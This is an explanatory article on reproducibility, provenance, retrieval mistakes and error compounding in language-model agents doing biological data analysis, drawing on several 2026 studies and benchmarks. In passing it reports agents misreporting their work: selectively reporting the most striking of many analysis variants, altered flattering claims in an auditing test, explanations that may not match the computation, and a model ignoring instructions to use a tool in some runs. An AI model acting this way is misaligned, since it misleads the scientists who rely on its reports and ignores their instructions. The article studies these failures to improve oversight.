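Even a well-confined agent can produce an analysis that nobody can repeat. In *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026) list three things needed to repeat any computation: the data, the code and the software environment that runs the code. They then ask whether the language model is on the "data path", meaning that data pass through it on the way to the result. The model is off the data path if someone could rerun the analysis from inputs to results without calling a language model.

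Dunn and colleagues give the example of a sample sheet whose column for sex contains "male", "M" and "male (from freezer 3)". If the model reads the sheet and returns a clean version, it is on the data path, and repeating the step requires the same model. If the model instead writes a short script that cleans the column, it is off the data path, and anyone can inspect the script and rerun it even after the model is no longer available.

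Companies withdraw language models fairly quickly. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for language models that researchers had used. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, and 78% of these were of commercial models that users can't download. In 42% of the mentions, the company had already withdrawn the model when the paper came out or was due to do so within two years. The median time from publication to withdrawal was 538 days. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

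A hosted model can also change while it keeps its name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked the accuracy of GPT models on a materials-science task for 18 months, and reports that an update on one day in November 2024 shifted a model's typical prediction error by nearly half an electronvolt. The harness changes as well, including its rules for summarising or cutting earlier material in a long run, and users often can't see those rules or keep them fixed. Dunn and colleagues note that Anthropic releases new versions of its harness Claude Code almost daily.

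Randomness is a separate problem, because a language model usually draws each fragment of text at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the model should always take the most likely fragment, but its output can still vary. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the grouping can alter the order of the sums. When two fragments are almost equally likely, the rounding difference may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the run can then differ too. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) adds differences in hardware and stored memory contents to the possible causes, none of which the user controls.

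Ordinary software causes problems even when no language model is involved. In one survey that Dunn and colleagues cite, researchers tried to install 98 published tools by following each tool's instructions and could not install 28% of them at all. If an agent installs whatever version of a tool is current, a repeat run may use a different version without anyone having decided to change it.

Reference databases change too. Suppose next year's release of the pathway database adds 50 genes to the blood study's 100-gene pathway, and none of them is on the list of differing genes. The number of pathway genes expected on the list by chance would rise from 2 to 3, and the probability of finding 8 or more would rise about tenfold, to about 1 in 90. That could remove the pathway from the results, although the patients' data are the same.

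Finally, a script that reruns perfectly may not show how the agent arrived at it. Corpas and colleagues describe a researcher who asks an agent for a dozen variants of an analysis, with slightly different filters or corrections, and reports the most striking one. If there were no real effect and the variants were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Results from variants run on the same data are correlated, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Dunn and colleagues add that this can happen without any intention to cheat. An agent may make a long series of reasonable choices that depend on the data without listing them.

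### What the technical remedies fix

Containers package software so that another laboratory can run the same versions. Workflow languages document commands by describing each program, its inputs and its settings in a standard form. *Coala* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that combines the two. The agent picks a tool from a menu and fills in the settings. Ordinary software then runs the tool in a container and records the exact command and the container's hash, a short code that changes if the container's contents change.

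Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 four tasks with and without Coala. It completed all four with Coala but failed three as a plain chatbot, either because software was missing or because it wrote a substitute script that gave wrong results. Four tasks are too few to estimate a success rate. Coala also needs a description of each tool in the Common Workflow Language, which new tools often lack. The model still chooses the tools, so the same request could lead to a different analysis next month, even if both analyses are equally well documented.

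To remove that variation, the group can run the final analysis without the model. After the agent has explored the data, the group saves the steps it wants to keep as an ordinary pipeline, puts the software in a container, stores the reference files and reruns everything from the raw reads. In the blood study, this works for every step up to the table of enriched pathways. A person can check the written conclusion against that table.

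Corpas and colleagues suggest registering the planned sequence of steps and settings before the data arrive, so that software can compare the plan with what the agent actually ran. The log has to include failed and abandoned runs, because otherwise the comparison covers only the runs the agent kept.

Some steps, such as summarising free-text clinical notes, do need a model each time. An open-weight model, whose learned numbers are public, is safer for these. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a known version of an open-weight model is fixed, so anyone with enough computing power can run it later. Whether it gives exactly the same output may still depend on the hardware, the software that runs the model and the sampling settings. A fixed model will also repeat its mistakes. Closed models often perform better, according to Dunn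 and colleagues.

A group that uses a hosted model on the data path should at least record its exact version, the harness version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the time of each call. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) proposes a checklist that also covers how others will be able to replicate the work after the model is retired. Saving the model's raw output is probably the most useful precaution. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a case in which researchers queried language models again and could no longer run their own study as specified. They could still redo several of its analyses because they had kept 293 raw outputs and not just summary tables.

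### Tracing a claim with THREAD-Bio

Provenance is the record that links a claim to the data, decisions, software and sources behind it. W3C PROV, one of the existing standards for the computational part, describes which activity turned which inputs into which outputs, and who or what was responsible. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that this shows what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. Keeping every message and command doesn't solve this problem. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that a reviewer usually starts from a claim and asks what supports it, whereas a log lists events in the order they happened.

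Ang and colleagues propose THREAD-Bio, a reporting format that adds decisions and claims to the computational record. Its ten domains are the biological question and study design; data and reference provenance; the agent's specification; instructions and decision rights; tool execution; analytical validation; biological validation; human oversight; materials for reproducing the work; and ethics and governance.

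Take the claim that the patients' blood cells show a raised antiviral response. With a complete THREAD-Bio record, a reader could follow it back like this:

1. The claim. The biological validation entry gives its evidence state, here "statistically supported", and notes that nobody has confirmed it in other patients or with another method. The human oversight entry names the person who approved the wording.

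2. The enriched pathway. The data and reference entry gives the database release and the date of download. The analytical validation entry lists the genes that served as the background and the result of checking them.

3. The table of differing genes. The decision-rights entry shows that the agent recommended correcting for age and that a statistician agreed. The tool execution entry lists a crash and a retry with identical settings.

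4. The table of counts. The record gives the versions of the alignment program, genome build and annotation, and the reproducibility materials include the container. The agent specification identifies the model that chose the commands. The ethics and governance entry states whether any reads left the hospital.

5. The samples. The entry for the study design leaves out the two patients who had already begun treatment, but the list of files still has all ten. The reader can see the lost instruction because the record connects the files with the original question.

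Ang and colleagues ask only for a short decision record, not the model's private reasoning. An entry could be that the agent chose GRCh38 because the annotation used it, and rejected GRCh37 after a compatibility check. The stated reason is weaker evidence than the commands and files because, as Dunn and colleagues note, a model's explanation may not match the computation that produced its output. To keep the record readable, software can summarise routine operations and keep full entries for events such as dropping a sample or changing a statistical model.

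Existing systems keep parts of this record. According to Ang and colleagues, BRAD logs its decisions and links its answers to papers, CASSIA keeps the history of each cell label with its evidence and quality score, and AutoBA, an agent for several kinds of molecular data, documents failed attempts. *ChemLint*, a system for chemical data, makes a new file and logs an explanation whenever the agent changes a data set. Dunn and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Science stores each figure with the code, software environment and messages that produced it. For experiments at an X-ray facility, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) calls for records of who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action. Ang and colleagues did not consistently find a complete chain in the published reports from each biological claim back to the samples and the original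 question.

LEDGER tries to build such a chain automatically. It copies the log of an agent's session, and a language model groups the events and links claims to the supporting files and checks. The copied log is reliable, but the links are the model's interpretation and can be wrong. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two example sessions, which show how it works but not whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

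### Do the records help anyone find errors?

Nobody has yet tested THREAD-Bio, and Ang and colleagues say it needs revision or simplification if the burden outweighs the benefit. The best evidence on detailed records comes from Queen and colleagues, who tested their own system. They took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and had an auditing agent look for the altered ones. They scored the auditor with F1, which combines the share of altered claims it finds with the share of its accusations that are right. A perfect score is 1.

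The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the false ones when it had only the report. Auditors also did worse on the records of two other agents, where the evidence was often present but scattered. In one case, all three auditors failed to notice that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The way a record is organised seems to matter as well as its completeness.

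Queen and colleagues then gave eight people an hour each to look for planted errors in a paper about protein variants. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the full record and an auditing agent to question. In the group with the record and the agent, 14 of 33 reported problems matched a planted error, against 1 of 21 in the other group. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, and the benefit of the record can't be separated from that of the agent.

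In both tests, the planted errors were mismatches between the report and the work behind it. A good record makes these fairly easy to find because it contains the correct value. But if an agent uses an unsuitable set of background genes and reports it accurately, there is no mismatch to find, and the reviewer would have to know that the choice was wrong.

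## Finding the right papers, database records and reference files

An agent can report its sources accurately and still have chosen the wrong ones. The blood study needs an annotation file for counting reads, a pathway database for the enrichment step, and papers to support the claim of a raised antiviral response. The agent has to pick each of these from many near matches.

### Searching by similarity and searching by record

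Agents often find papers through text retrieval. Software splits the papers into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers, so that passages with related meanings have vectors close together. *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about genes and uses vectors of 1,536 numbers each.

The agent's query becomes a vector too, and the software compares it with the stored passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query vector a and a passage vector b, it is

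cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²)).

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per vector, a query (3, 4) and a passage (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The software ranks the passages by score and adds the top few to the model's input. By default, GeneGenie adds the top three from each collection. The model writes its answer from those passages, and the rest are left out of its input.

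Suppose the agent wants a paper showing that a certain gene becomes more active in human blood cells during a viral infection. A mouse study of the gene scores 0.86 and the relevant human study scores 0.81. If the harness passes on only the top result, the agent cites the mouse study. The score measures how similar a passage's text is to the query, and the word "mouse" may change it very little. A species filter discards every passage not labelled "human" before the software ranks the rest. The human study still scores 0.81 but now comes first. The filter needs very little computing time, but someone has to label the passages, and the filter also discards any human study without a label.

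A database query states conditions, such as species = human and gene symbol = CD274, and returns the records that meet them. The same query returns the same records until the database changes. However, the agent has to know which field to search and which terms the database uses. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for instance from a gene to its protein and from the protein to a disease. An agent can follow these links even if no single paper mentions both the gene and the disease, provided that someone has entered each one.

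Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the search retrieves. If a library holds 20 relevant papers and the agent retrieves 10 papers, 8 of them relevant, precision is 8 ÷ 10 = 80% and recall is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%. If it retrieves 50 papers, 18 of them relevant, recall rises to 90% but precision falls to 36%. Precision matters more when the agent needs support for one sentence, since one sound paper may be enough. Recall matters more when it has to collect every known sequence of a virus, because the search results don't show which sequences are missing.

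### Six kinds of mismatch

Retrieval misalignment takes several forms, which need different checks:

| Mismatch | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong species or tissue | A mouse study cited for human blood | Filter on species and tissue |
| Wrong genome build | A GRCh37 annotation used with reads aligned to GRCh38 | Compare the builds named in the two files |
| Outdated record | A gene identifier that the database has retired | Look it up in the current release |
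| Confused gene names | CD274, PD-L1 and B7-H1 treated as three genes | Convert every name to the official symbol |
| Retracted work | A withdrawn paper cited as evidence | Query an index of retractions |
| Unsupported citation | A real paper on the right gene that does not report the stated effect | Read the relevant passage |

### Gene names and invented identifiers

CD274, PD-L1 and B7-H1 are names for the same gene, so a text search for one may miss papers that use another. An agent that compiles a gene list from several papers may also count the gene three times. If three of the 8 pathway members in the enrichment example were this one gene, there would be only 6 distinct members, and the probability of finding at least that many by chance would be about 1 in 65 instead of 1 in 1,000.

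The opposite mistake is to merge two genes with similar names. *REPAIR* (2026) gives examples from training data that a language model wrote for a biomedical search system. In one, the passage marked as the correct match for a query about "bcl1" was about BCL2. A search system trained on such pairs may learn to treat the two genes as interchangeable. Similar names can make it difficult to pick the right gene even when the species is known. According to *BELXTR* (2026), about 70% of the gene mentions in one test collection had candidate names with spelling-similarity scores of 80 or above.

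More searching does not necessarily help. In a case from *BioHarness* (2026), a question used AGTIL, an old name for the gene ASIP. Repeated text searches returned unrelated genes because the retrieved papers did not contain the old name. A single call to a gene-naming service gave the right answer.

Database identifiers avoid the ambiguity of names, but a model that writes them from memory can get them wrong. *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks* (Forero, 2026) tested the free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek in January 2025. One task was to convert 100 human gene symbols into identifiers from Ensembl, a genome database. On average, the models got 5% right. For the gene ACAT1, Gemini gave the identifier of a different gene, HNRNPD. For ANKS6, ChatGPT gave an identifier that does not exist, and for a mouse gene, DeepSeek gave one that Ensembl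 had retired.

Those models, which included Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, are now outdated, so the 5% figure is weak evidence about current agents. But all six wrote working code for a plot at the first attempt. This suggests that even a weak model can be used more safely if it writes a script to look up the identifiers.

In a newer test, reported in *PRAXIS*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write descriptions of biological research cases without tools, then looked up the identifiers in databases. They found errors in 13 of 30 drug records (43%) and in 3 of 10 cases about cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging molecules. Most of the drug errors involved the wrong record or form of a real compound. They found no identifier errors in ten cases each on proteins, gene editing and large-scale molecular data.

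This looks like a large improvement for genes, but it doesn't replicate Forero's experiment. Forero picked the genes at random, while Claude wrote the whole case and may have chosen familiar genes. Ten cases without an error are also compatible with a true error rate of about one in four.

The form of an identifier probably also matters. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) distinguishes identifiers that resemble a name, such as TP53 for "tumor protein p53", from arbitrary ones, such as GO:0005634 for "nucleus". A model can partly work out an identifier that resembles the name, but it must have memorised an arbitrary one. Ensembl identifiers are arbitrary, which may help explain the very low scores in 2025.

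Models also differ in how reliably they label unfamiliar names as unknown. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" as an answer. GPT-5 correctly treated 97.5% of the names as unknown, while the small model Llama 3.2 3B did so for only 8% and classified the rest as if they were real species. A laboratory could run a similar test with a few invented gene names before relying on an agent's answers about obscure genes.

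### What database tools improve

The best evidence for exact queries comes from Nasri, Gurev and colleagues' *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026). They wrote 120 requests for virus sequences in public databases run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). A typical request combined six conditions, such as host, place, collection date and sequence length. For each request, they found the correct number of records by hand on the NCBI website.

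Six agents tried every request three times. They then repeated the test with instructions to use gget virus, a program that the researchers had written to carry out such searches in a fixed way. The share of exactly correct counts was:

| Agent | Unaided | With gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
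| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Newer models did much better without the tool, so the tool now helps less. GPT-5.5 still got nearly one answer in eleven wrong, and because its repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, asking it again would rarely have exposed an error.

Some unaided agents undercounted because NCBI sends records in batches of up to 1,000 and the agents stopped before the last batch. Others applied the conditions wrongly, and accuracy fell sharply with more than three or four conditions. One request was for influenza sequences from Korea. Three records qualified, but they had "Korea" in the virus name, an empty location field and only "Asia" in the region field. A simple location filter would have missed all three, but gget virus also searches the name.

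The comparison probably favours gget virus somewhat, because its filters imitate those of the NCBI website, which also supplied the correct counts. The marking compared only the number of records, so an agent that retrieved the wrong records could in principle have passed if their number was correct. Most agents worked faster with the tool, but its automatic retries can lengthen the slowest searches when NCBI's servers are unstable. The tool also can't correct mistakes in the database. Some agents spoiled a correct result by filtering it again, and GPT-5.2-pro didn't use the tool in 25 of its 360 runs, despite being instructed to.

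GeneGenie combines text retrieval with database calls. Abdelsalam and colleagues tested it on 1,600 questions about genes, with six models from 2025 or earlier. The best version, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 72.4% correctly, while the best model without retrieval or tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 15.8%. The marking required an exact match, and only GeneGenie received detailed instructions on how to format its answers, so these scores probably overstate the gap in knowledge. But format probably doesn't explain all of it, because two language models that judged the answers scored the GeneGenie versions over 4 points higher, on average, on a 10-point scale.

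The gains varied greatly with the type of question. *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* describes one type, in which the system must give the symbol of a randomly chosen gene from its Ensembl identifier. GeneGenie scored 98% on these questions, but only 36% on the chromosome where a gene lies and 3% on whether genes code for proteins, although databases hold both facts. On questions about old gene names, it sometimes found the official symbol in a database and then repeated the name from the question. Answers took an average of 15.0 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.3 seconds with GPT-4o. Abdelsalam and colleagues did not test text retrieval and database calls separately, so their shares of the improvement are unknown.

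The usefulness of a database call depends on the request. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) lists errors such as choosing the wrong service, confusing NCBI's gene database with its catalogue of inherited disorders, and stopping after the first few names of a gene. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) found in *LABBench2* that web search and code helped models a great deal in finding papers, but questions about specific database records remained among the hardest.

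### Retracted papers

Text retrieval will rank a retracted paper as highly as any other unless it is marked as retracted, and language models are poor at recognising retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers retracted before October 2023. GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%. When a model reported a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

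The training data may be part of the cause. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that one large collection of scientific papers used for training contains about 12,229 retracted papers. Of the retracted papers checked, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

Recent papers can also lead an agent to retracted work. In a random sample of 400 retracted papers, 53% were cited a year or more after their retraction. A harness could automatically check every citation against a public index of research such as OpenAlex, which contained 397 of the 400 papers and correctly marked 392 as retracted. The sample included only papers retracted at least two years earlier, so coverage of recent retractions may be worse.

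*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score equal to 1 minus the ratio of retracted papers cited without a warning to citations that support a claim. A report that cites one retracted paper without a warning among 40 supporting citations would score 1 − 1/40 = 0.975. The score would be this high even if the main conclusion depended on the retracted paper, so a reader also needs to know which claim that paper supports.

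### Citations that do not support the sentence

A few years ago, the main worry was that models invented references. *AI-assisted peer review* cites a study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Agents with web access now usually cite real pages, but the pages often don't support the claims they are cited for.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and supported the claim. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the citations were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. The questions covered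 general topics, so the error rates may differ in biology.

The models' citations supported fewer of their claims when they were allowed to search more. The pages GPT-5.4 cited supported 79% of its claims with a limit of two tool calls, but 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

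The method may exaggerate the problem. The program assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have applied to only some of them. It also counted uncertain cases as failures. Even so, the results are a good reason not to accept a working link to a relevant paper as evidence for a claim.

An agent can also cite a paper whose finding is about a different organism from the one in its claim. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* warns that models transfer findings from one organism or clinical context to another, and advises authors to inspect the cited paper. A laboratory can speed up this check by requiring the agent to quote the supporting passage and name the species and tissue beside each claim. A reviewer still has to compare the quotation with the paper, at least for the most important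 claims.

### Verification agents and the PRAXIS case library

Some systems hand part of the checking to another agent. In *GeneAgent*, a language model describes what a set of genes does. A verification agent then splits the description into claims, looks up the genes in curated databases, and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted. This can catch a wrong statement about a known gene, but it is less useful for a new finding, which the databases won't contain yet.

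Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViroBioTree*, use fixed rules instead of a language model. Their system stores evidence about viral proteins as a tree, with links from each protein to its annotations, structures and other records. A rule-based agent then scores the evidence for a predicted function:

score = 0.30 × annotation + 0.25 × structure + 0.25 × attention + 0.10 × reliability − 0.30 × conflict.

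"Attention" refers to the parts of the sequence that the prediction model weighted most heavily. The system rates the support as strong if the score is at least 0.75 and nothing contradicts the prediction. If each kind of evidence counts for at most 1, a protein with a reviewed annotation and a known structure can reach only 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.65 without attention evidence. A strong rating therefore requires some evidence from the same model that made the prediction. Lai and colleagues had no expert-labelled examples for setting the weights.

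They also compared the tree with ordinary vector retrieval on 20 tasks. The tree had higher recall on three of the four types of task. On the fourth, finding evidence for a protein's function, its recall was 51%, against 53% for vector retrieval and 63% for a version that added the surrounding text. With only five tasks of each type, these differences may be due to chance. The scoring also counted any record of the expected type as correct, even if it was biologically wrong.

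In another test, Lai and colleagues cut 20% of the words from some queries. Precision stayed at 100%, but only about a third of the records found by either search were found by both. This measure of precision can therefore stay high even when the evidence retrieved changes substantially.

PRAXIS combines checks on identifiers with a library of earlier work. The library contains 278 cases, 110 "negative cases" that describe failed or unsuitable approaches, 156 rules and 150 executable workflows. Before planning a new task, the agent retrieves similar cases and the relevant warnings. Validator programs then look up the identifiers and check the outputs.

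The validators repaired all 13 errors in the drug records by searching for the compound's name. A spot check found 12 of the repairs acceptable and flagged one for human review because the correct chemical form was ambiguous. A validator has to compare names as well as confirm that an identifier exists. For example, Gemini gave a valid identifier for ACAT1 that belonged to another gene.

Ma and colleagues also measured how well the agent found earlier cases. On average, 68.3% of the relevant cases appeared in its top ten results, compared with 64.6% for a standard keyword search. A simple combination of text, tags and software names found only 36.0%, because the weaker signals pushed good matches down the list. But any case from the same field counted as relevant, so the test doesn't show that the agent found the most useful one.

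The library made more difference to the advice. Ma and colleagues gave the agent 55 new tasks and counted scientifically unsafe recommendations, such as applying a method where it doesn't work. The rate was 58% without the library and 55% with the successful cases alone. It fell to 36% when they added the negative cases and to 22% with the whole library. In one task, the agent without the library planned to rely on one program to predict how drugs bind to a protein. With the library, it required a second program and warned that results for the normal protein did not apply to a mutant form.

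The safety check used fixed keyword rules, so an answer may have passed because it contained the expected warning. Even with the full library, 12 of the 55 answers failed. The main drawback is the expert time needed, since researchers have to review each practical case before it enters the library. Ma and colleagues do not report how many hours this took. They warn that an error in an unreviewed case can spread to later tasks, and that overly cautious negative cases can make an agent avoid approaches that would have worked.

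## Carrying an analysis through many dependent steps

Even with the right reference files, an agent has to take many steps to get from raw reads to a conclusion, and most of them use the output of an earlier step. A small error rate per step can therefore lead to a large error rate for the whole analysis.

Suppose that each step is right with probability p, regardless of what happened in the other steps. The probability that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete ten steps without an error 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

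n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 14 steps at p = 95% and about 69 at p = 99%. Cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 1% makes the chain an agent can complete at that success rate about five times as long. An agent can therefore do most of the work correctly and still fail. In tests of complete scientific workflows, the research institute Ai2 (2026) found that an agent often completed 60–70% of the required steps without finishing the task.

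### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents violate all three assumptions, and sometimes do better than it predicts as a result.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. Every turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to include more or fewer wrong totals. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more wrong totals. Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect, so it is probably a smaller problem for current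 agents.

Errors also cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, mostly in programming and general computer use, with 102 from BixBench. In programming, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At these rates, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. If errors were independent, ten steps in a row would be free of them 61% of the time. Because they cluster, the figure is about 74% (0.97¹⁰), but a run that does go wrong tends to contain many errors.

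Agents can also improve their odds by correcting their errors. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, its effective success rate per step rises from p to p + r(1 − p). With p = 95% and r = 50%, the chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 78%. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. The figure was 72% in programming and 19% in computer use, a difference the researchers attribute to the feedback from programmers' tools. An agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong, and can later use the test to check whether the repair worked.

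Biological analysis offers fewer such signals. In the blood study, no program would raise an error if the table still included the two treated patients. In the BixBench runs, agents tended to miss their mistakes and to fail to fix them, although Rahman and colleagues treat this comparison as tentative because the sample was small.

### BixBench3: whole studies from raw data

In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) at the company Edison Scientific turned 20 published studies into tasks to test how far agents get with a complete study. The agent receives the raw data, the research question and instructions that specify the programs, settings and comparisons. It has to carry out the prescribed method and produce 4 to 14 artifacts per task, 138 in total.

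One task concerns worms that lack a working copy of the gene *tcer-1*. The agent has to process two kinds of RNA from two mutant strains and from normal worms, compare each mutant with the normal strain, and then find genes for which one kind of RNA went up and the other went down. The agent has up to 24 hours per task on a machine with 32 processor cores and 500 GB of disk space. A language model screens its requests for web access and blocks any that could reveal the answers.

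Software compares each artifact with the published version. For a table of counts, it multiplies one score for having the right genes, one for having the right samples, and one for how closely the numbers agree. The artifact passes if the product is at least 0.80, so scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.88 give 0.79, which fails. After experts had rated 25 artifacts, Koch and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of those the experts considered good enough to support the original interpretation. Some of these acceptable artifacts almost certainly scored below the average, so the benchmark probably fails some usable work.

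Thirteen models attempted each task once. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of 0.48, so about half of its artifacts passed. Kimi K3 scored 0.47, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.46, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0. Claude Opus 5 came seventh with 0.41, largely because it broke the rules for output files on three tasks, for example by renaming columns. Without those tasks it would have been second, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol. A person could correct the column names in a minute, but a program written for the original names might crash or skip the data.

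An average attempt took 6.8 hours, cost $43 and processed 102 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The most expensive attempt cost $525. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. On Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* leaderboard (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.25 at $129 per task, while Kimi K3 scored 0.47 at $15.

Newer models have done only slightly better. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon took the lead with a score of 0.52 at $59 per task, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.50 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.49. The benchmark has 20 tasks, so the rise from 0.48 to 0.52 is equivalent to less than one extra task. A laboratory with a limited budget may care more about the cheaper models, such as GPT-6 Luna, which scored 0.37 at $1.18 per task.

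The average score fell from 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data to 0.34 between 50 and 100 GB, and to 0.10 above 100 GB. Koch and colleagues suggest that large data sets and long chains both give early errors more time to accumulate. Practical limits may also explain part of the fall, since working copies of a 200 GB data set can fill a 500 GB disk and a slow alignment can use up most of the 24 hours. A laboratory with larger machines might see a smaller drop.

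### Why the second stage scored higher than the first

Koch and colleagues also sorted the artifacts by depth, meaning the number of analysis stages that separate them from the raw data:

| Depth | Example | Artifacts | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Table of read counts | 56 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Table of differing genes | 44 | 0.44 |
| 3 or more | Enriched pathways | 38 | 0.24 |

The simple model can't produce this pattern. In that model, a table of differing genes is right only when the table of counts is right, so its pass rate can't exceed 0.30. In their abstract, Koch and colleagues combine the first two depths into one figure, 0.36, and compare it with 0.24, so the results look like a steady decline.

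One likely reason for the rise is that an artifact can fail the comparison and still be good enough for the next stage. In many RNA experiments, the machine reads each fragment from both ends. A program may count the two reads separately or count the fragment once, so one table can have values twice as high as another. BixBench3's measure of agreement would be below 0.8 even if the two tables otherwise matched perfectly, unless the software first converted the values to logarithms. But the ratio of patients' values to controls' values is the same in both tables, so the sizes of the differences between the groups would still match the published ones.

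The three depths also contain different artifacts from different studies. Some studies contribute a dozen or more artifacts and others only four, so a few tables of counts that are hard to get right could pull down the average at depth 1. To measure compounding properly, one would have to compare how often each table of differing genes passes when the counts behind it are right and when they are wrong.

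Depth is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Getting from raw reads to counts may involve installing software, building an index of the genome, aligning every sample and recovering from several crashes, while comparing two groups in a finished table may take one short script. The average run had 695 model turns, and probably more of them went into the early stages than one would expect from the depth numbers.

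The fall at depth 3 is more consistent with compounding. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse there than at the earlier depths. However, scores for these artifacts also fall most when an agent runs out of time, because a missing file scores zero.

### OmicsBench: one request at a time

BixBench3 gives the agent a whole study in one request, but many scientists ask for one piece, look at it and then ask for the next. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tests agents in this stepwise way on 97 tasks from published studies, with 662 subtasks in total and typically seven per task. Each subtask arrives as a new message in the same session, and the agent can still use its earlier files. It has 30 minutes per attempt and no network access. The largest data set is 8.4 GB, so data size should matter much less than in BixBench3.

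In one task, the agent studies a rare type of kidney cell. It first lists the genes that best distinguish these cells from their ordinary neighbours. In later subtasks, it must work out how four named genes change as ordinary cells turn into the rare type, and which regulatory proteins become more or less active.

Shaked and Nagisetty tested 14 combinations of 12 models and three harnesses. Without feedback, average scores ranged from 0.43 for Grok 4.3 to 0.57 for Claude Opus 5. In a second set of runs, an agent that scored below 0.7 on a subtask was told that its answer fell short and could try twice more. The averages then ranged from 0.54 to 0.67.

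These scores include partial credit, so they are higher than pass rates would be. Among subtasks that did not rely solely on multiple-choice answers, agents scored at least 0.7 on 15–24% at the first attempt and on 22–34% within three attempts. These figures are not directly comparable with those from BixBench3, which has different tasks and a different pass mark.

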